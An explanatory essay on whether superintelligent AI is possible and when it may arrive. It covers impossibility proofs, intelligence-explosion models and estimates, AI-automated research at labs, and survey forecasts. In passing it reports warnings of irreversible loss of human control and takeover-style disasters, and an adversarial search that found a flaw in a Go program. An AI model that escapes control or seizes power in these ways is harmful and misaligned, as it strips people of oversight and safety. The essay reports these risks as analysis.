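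The theorem is that no method can do this in time that grows only as a power of n. It assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation, closely related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The growth rate matters because, for n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

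The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some source of yes-or-no data, either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that no fast method can always determine which is the case. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the engineer could run it on these data and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would show, with high probability, that none does. This would be a fast way to determine which case holds, which Hirahara showed is impossible, so the fast learning method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

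*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The data in the story about Dr. Ingenia come from human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its answers as a cipher does. Human behaviour has far more structure, which a learning method can exploit. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would also show that computers can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although a neural network did the latter in 2012.

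The argument then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour may still be one of them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he points out that a valid proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has supplied.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from natural history. If physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and producing them is an intractable problem, then either the conjecture behind the theorem is false or Earth was exponentially lucky. He finds the luck harder to believe. But the observation about lucky planets also applies here, so his argument casts doubt on the theorem's conclusion without refuting it.

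### Octopuses, Go and most other tasks

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether general intelligence exists, arguing that intelligence is always specialised for an environment. On this view, a human brain is specialised for the problem of being human and an octopus's brain for being an octopus, and neither would do well in the other's body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that being human is a much more general problem than being an octopus, which is why humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't.

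The "no free lunch" theorems give Chollet's view some support. They imply that, averaged over all conceivable problems, no learning method is better than any other. But Guerzhoy notes that a good method exists for any particular computable problem. The real world has many regularities, and a machine suited to them could surpass people at everything they care about, even if it would be useless in a universe of random noise. Chollet's stronger argument is that a mind depends on its surroundings. For example, a machine with brilliant ideas about aircraft would still need wind tunnels and test flights.

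Machines have surpassed the best humans in some narrow fields. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, more than a person playing four games a day could play in 3,000 years. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. The theorem about Dr. Ingenia, even if it were sound, would not apply to AlphaGo Zero, because it concerns learning to behave like people from examples of what they do, and AlphaGo Zero had no such examples.

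A program that plays at a superhuman level can still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws. A general would want to know about such a flaw in a military system before an enemy found it.

Go is also unusually easy to practise. Its rules are complete, a simulated game is exactly like a real one and takes little computing power, and every game ends with a clear result. Chemists have only rough simulations of most reactions, and military planners cannot test plans for a war over Taiwan by fighting it repeatedly. To do as well at most other tasks, a machine would have to learn from fewer attempts, with slower and less certain feedback.

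A machine that surpassed the best human minds would also have to connect one field with another. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a person who can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the scene in a novel. They argue that developers can't match this range by building a program for each ability and joining them up, but this argument relies on the same theorem and has the same gap. Chalmers leaves the question open, because a machine might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science or at waging war. He expects that enough abilities will improve together for the result to be important, though he can't show which ones. Language models already do many kinds of work with a single set of parameters, but researchers disagree about how far that approach can go.

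### From possible to built

None of these objections shows that a machine smarter than the smartest humans is impossible, but that doesn't mean one will appear. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, but nobody walked there again for more than fifty years, largely because governments didn't want to pay for it. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but laws and public disapproval have apparently kept anyone from cloning a person.

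Those who predict that the machine will eventually appear have the easier case to make, because a ban would have to hold every year to prove them wrong. If the chance that somebody breaks the ban is 2% a year, the ban has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. Better enforcement would improve the ban's chances, and a catastrophe could end the attempts altogether.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people choose not to build the machine or stop others from building it. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point. Their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Officials who reason this way remove one of the main obstacles to building the machine, and they may do so even if no foreign power is trying to build it.

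## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each machine designs a better successor. I. J. Good thought such a loop would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but he was too confident, because better designers may face harder problems. If the problems get harder faster than the designers improve, progress slows down.

The speed of self-improvement matters to strategists because it determines how much advantage a lead gives. If progress continues at a steady pace, a rival four months behind will have the leading state's current systems in four months. If AI research speeds up a hundredfold, four months of it would equal about 33 years at the old pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make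 a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Many researchers take such speeds seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of participants saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

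### Doubling times

A simple model uses one number, r, to compare how fast AI researchers improve with how fast research problems get harder. r is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means how much work a program gets out of a given chip, so when it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. To double software quality, the total research effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers supply it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings improve software quality roughly a thousandfold.

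| r | Change in time per doubling | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer each time | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | about 18 years |
| 1 | none | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter each time | 4, 3.3, 2.7, 2.2, 1.8 | about 19 months |

When r is 1.4, the doubling times add up to only about 22 months, however many doublings are included. Taken literally, the formula implies that the software would become infinitely good before the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual view is that the formula might describe events well for a while, until some limit stopped the process.

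In the model, r also determines whether a lead shrinks, holds steady or grows. If two states follow the same path four months apart, the leader's software starts out twice as good as the follower's. Twenty months after the leader began, its software is about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.7, still twice as good if r is 1, and about 35 times as good if r is 1.4.

Even then, the follower reaches the same limits four months after the leader. An explosion would give the leader a very large advantage for a short time, and whether it lasted longer would depend on how the leader used it.

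### Estimates of r

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Research effort combines staff and the computing power they use. If both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The group assumes that both triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the borderline.

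These inputs are rough. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates, in which efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models, or tenfold for the whole process. If research effort still triples, r would be about 0.8 with the lower figure and 2.1 with the higher one. The available data therefore can't establish whether r is above or below 1.

An r above 1 might not be enough for an explosion either. The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software quality does, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips didn't, many of the researchers might have to wait to test their ideas.

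Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. Progress accelerates by itself, without more staff or chips, if

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1.

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On this scale, the last factor is about 6.5. If r is 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

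To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the researchers think its effect on productivity may have been about zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The product in the condition is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

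On these figures, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. The true product may have been lower, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so their calculation doesn't rule out an explosion in the near future.

AI could also improve more than software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI might design better chips, or help to build and run more chip factories. If the software loop fades, the others could still produce an intelligence explosion, though it might start more gradually. The type of explosion matters to a state that hopes to win a race, because Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate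 power in one country or company, while one that involved the whole chip industry would spread it across many countries.

### How short a generation can get

The simple model treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can use that model to build the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. He shows that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. With times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so a singularity never arrives. It also never arrives if generations can't get shorter than some minimum, however much each one improves on the last.

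Such a minimum seems very likely. In the example with r at 1.4, the eighth doubling takes one month and the fifteenth about a week. If each new model brings one doubling and takes at least a month to design, train and test, the pace stops rising at the eighth doubling. But one doubling a month still makes the software about 4,000 times better every year, compared with eight times at the start.

Ord finds a course of this kind quite plausible. Progress would speed up as AI took over from human researchers, settle at a new and much faster rate, and level off as it approached a limit. The limit could come from the available training data, from the design of chips or neural networks, or from weaknesses in the AI that started the process. It could be far below the highest possible intelligence. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity that has the same threshold of 1, and he doesn't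 estimate it.)

Even without a mathematical singularity, AI could progress fast enough to worry a government. As Ord points out, research that ran ten times faster at a steady rate would fit a decade of progress into each year. Gradual progress could also be dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

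The model with r also measures only efficiency. It predicts that more AI researchers will run on the same chips, which Ord calls a labour explosion, but not that any of them will be more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) had already distinguished an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. How much more intelligent those successors would be is unclear, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure intelligence.

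### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues list his paper among what may be the strongest criticisms of the idea.

One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the mid-2010s doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

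This example is weaker than it looks, because r already takes diminishing returns into account. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and transistor numbers doubled about 20 times over the same period, so r was roughly 5. A field with an r of 5 still needs more and more people to keep up its pace, but it would accelerate if each doubling of performance also doubled the number of researchers. Thorstad's point is a stronger objection to accelerating progress in AI software, where estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and research may not yield returns as high as it did in chips.

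Thorstad also argues that progress can be held up by whatever is essential and hard to improve. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in software. In their example, training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would just double. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

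Defenders can reply that AI researchers would direct their effort at the bottleneck. They might learn to do the remaining 10% of the project, or find ways to get more from each experiment. The evidence on whether they could is poor. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

Another objection is that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. This makes linear gains in chess ratings poor evidence against explosive improvement in AI, although the choice of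 scale doesn't show that such improvement will happen.

Thorstad's broadest objection is that proponents of an intelligence explosion haven't met their burden of proof. An explosion requires growth to keep accelerating through many doublings, which is rare, and he finds the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom too thin to support such a claim. This was a fair criticism, because the debate had long relied on thought experiments. AI companies have since begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

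### AI research done by AI

By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to company figures cited in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic describes this as the share of the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat the exact number with caution. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

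Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. By this simple calculation, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace and 90% to make it ten times as fast. The speed-up is small at first and grows quickly as AI's share of the work nears 100%, so a small speed-up now is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

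Other figures on AI's contribution are also hard to convert into speed. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic data showing that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but extra code doesn't necessarily make a better model. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. People can also misjudge such gains badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

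Two other findings don't depend on how productive people feel. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share may have been tiny at first, but a company short of chips presumably wouldn't use them this way unless it valued the results.

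The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads AI models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models could be writing far more code without getting much better at the research that an intelligence explosion requires.

One explanation is the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose results a program can check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at choosing which ideas are worth pursuing. An explosion limited to checkable tasks could transform programming and parts of mathematics while leaving messier work almost unchanged. It would give a general better cyber tools but perhaps not better strategy. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress could still spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered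 how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

Observers already disagreed about what the companies' use of AI in their research meant before these figures appeared. In July 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research. According to its report, some observers see the companies' use of AI as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

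### The warning of September 2026

Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors published their paper on 28 September 2026. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This requires much less than infinite growth, and most of Ord's doubts about singularities don't apply to it.

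Chan and colleagues base their argument on the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI in parallel, and each improvement could increase that workforce again. They say preliminary evidence suggests this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

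This sounds more confident than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but the two papers mostly address different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI speeds up AI research now, while people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens once people no longer have to. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, difficulties with full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

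Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, but readers may still suspect them of overrating the technology that their companies sell. The two men can also see data that the companies don't publish, and their recommendations would subject those companies to resident auditors and possibly to a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow.

The authors also write that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Even the prospect of a decisive lead, they and Katzke and Futerman warn, could provoke an international conflict.

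Governments would need better data to judge how likely an explosion is. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times. With these figures, outsiders could estimate r and the strength of the feedback loop much more precisely. But Ord cautions that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions, because returns may later rise or fall.

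## What surveys and forecasts say about timing

Premise 2 of the military argument is that a machine smarter than the smartest humans may arrive soon enough to matter to decisions governments make now. Forecasts since 2023 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Most are about machines that match or replace human workers, because few surveys include a question about when superintelligence will arrive.

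### Medians and spreads

Forecasters usually report a median arrival date, the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 2034 median alone doesn't show that he thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2027 as after 2045 or never.

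The probability that such a forecast gives to early dates may matter more to a government than the median date, since governments have to prepare for dangers that are much less than 50% likely. Even a late median can matter to an armed force, because a submarine ordered today may still be in service in the 2060s.

The most likely single year can also differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, then 10%, 9%, 8%, 6% and 5% in the next five years, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2032. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 2027 in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an AI takeoff, because it was their most likely year. They have since added a note that their medians were somewhat later.

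A group's median forecast can also hide disagreement. If half the members were certain of arrival in 2030 and the other half of arrival in 2100, the group's average probability of arrival would stay at 50% for seventy years, and any year in between could be the median.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known date comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey. AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found 18,459 working email addresses. It received 2,778 responses (15%). It offered participants $50 and kept the invitations vague so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not reply disproportionately.

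Of these, 1,714 gave usable dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

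The format of the question made a large difference. Half of the respondents named the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their 50% date was 17 years away, or about 2040. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead, and their 50% date was 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats, which AI Impacts weights equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

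AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Their answers predate all the models of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might well give a different date now.

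### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, 774 respondents also estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Together they gave it a 50% chance of being possible by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The two dates imply that machines will be able to do every task in 2047 but not every job until the next century. This is strange, because a job consists largely of tasks. If a machine could do everything a nurse does, and do it better and more cheaply, it could presumably do nursing.

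AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap, but suggests several explanations. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisturbed. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible.

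The statistical method may contribute too. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. For respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the last date in the question about occupations was 2073, 50 years away, so any estimate they contributed for 2116 came from the shape of the fitted curve.

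The 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation were more than sixty years apart in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years apart in December 2024, when the date for full automation was 2098. The 10% dates are much closer together. In 2023 they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, so the two sets of answers are fairly consistent in giving some chance of very capable machines soon.

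Rendall and colleagues cite the 2047 date in their paper on the dangers of an AI race. A strategist who preferred the 2116 date could cite the same survey just as accurately and conclude that the problem will not arise this century.

### Panels, platforms and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a later date than the HLMI surveys for a somewhat easier goal. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave the same chance by 2047.

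Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the 50% date would be later without the assumption.

The same panel expected much faster progress in programming. The median expert thought that by 2030 an AI model would probably succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups therefore expected about two decades between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk job.

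Such results are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the institute's expert panel, states that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter pointed out that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert certain that progress would fall on the border between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect the panel to split evenly and so answer 50%.

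Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted earlier dates. In July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. For the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a complicated model car, the median was October 2032. That forecast had moved later from roughly 2031 at the start of 2025, even as AI models improved.

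Some polls cover methods as well as dates. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the models of 2026, but doubts remained in a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% of them thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods were enough.

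In the same poll, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66% before rounding. At least 18% of respondents must therefore believe that AGI needs a breakthrough but will still be here within five years.

### Superintelligence in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes some of the earliest dates. Its forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A leading company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to superintelligence, outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

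*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks than the group had expected. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group also acknowledged that its original method had a serious weakness, because nobody knew how long a task an AI must complete before it could replace programmers.

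A larger change followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. For example, if the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 were 50% without a slowdown, and there were a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

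Their main new evidence was a report that METR had published five days earlier. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI progress was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had previously found no sustained acceleration of that size. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one of its co-founders said that this evidence could have helped competitors.

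Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several methods. Extending recent trends in a straight line or a simple curve gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. Many of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

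Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In October, before the METR report, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner had suggested a year to 18 months, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. The defence news site Defense One soon reported the warnings to a military readership in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

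Tadepalli (2026) gives several reasons for doubt in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and an AI that excelled at this might still lack data about other fields. The report therefore provides little evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which people who expect superintelligence later usually doubt.

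He also distrusts the productivity figures that outsiders used to explain the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold gain, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their staff to avoid going back to an older model. He calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

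In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks it would be a mistake either to dismiss superintelligence that year or to expect it. Small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Respondents | Asked | Condition | 50% date |
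|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 1,714 AI authors | October 2023 | no major disruption of science | 2047 |
| Same survey | machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 774 AI authors | October 2023 | none stated | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024, from Portfolio | HLMI | some of 1,580 AI authors | December 2024 | presumably as in 2023 | 2042 |
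| Same survey | every occupation | some of 1,580 AI authors | December 2024 | presumably as in 2023 | 2098 |
| AAAI | AGI from scaling current approaches | 475, mostly researchers | published 2025 | current approaches only | no date; 76% thought it unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | expert panel | April–May 2026 | arrival before 2100 | 2050 |
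| Same survey | same | superforecasters | April–May 2026 | arrival before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | about 1,800 volunteers | July 2026 | none | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | about 1,900 volunteers | July 2026 | none | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, from Playtech | AI at least equal to a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers | October 2026 | none | within 3–5 years |
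| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | presumably no slowdown | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | presumably no slowdown | end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | the authors | November 2026 | no substantial slowdown | during 2027 |
| Same forecast | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | the authors | November 2026 | no substantial slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

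Much of the spread in forecast dates comes from how the questions are asked. In one 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, and changing the question format moved it by 17. Superforecasters and experts asked in 2026 differed by only three years.

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to be at least as capable as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive before 2028, about twenty years before the panel's median date. The panel answered six months earlier, before the METR report, and its members might now give earlier dates. But the two groups would probably still disagree widely, because the METR evidence doesn't settle whether skill at AI research will spread to other work.

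### The forecasters' record

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that machines could do any human work by 1985, and I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that a machine more intelligent than any human would exist by 2000. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists these and other failures. It includes only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

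More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

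After joining the expert panel in August 2025, Todd also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

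The forecasts were probably furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its model had solved one. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated the proof, which could take years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

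Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, and there has been none. So even if they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests and mathematics, they may not be wrong about when it could replace people at most work.

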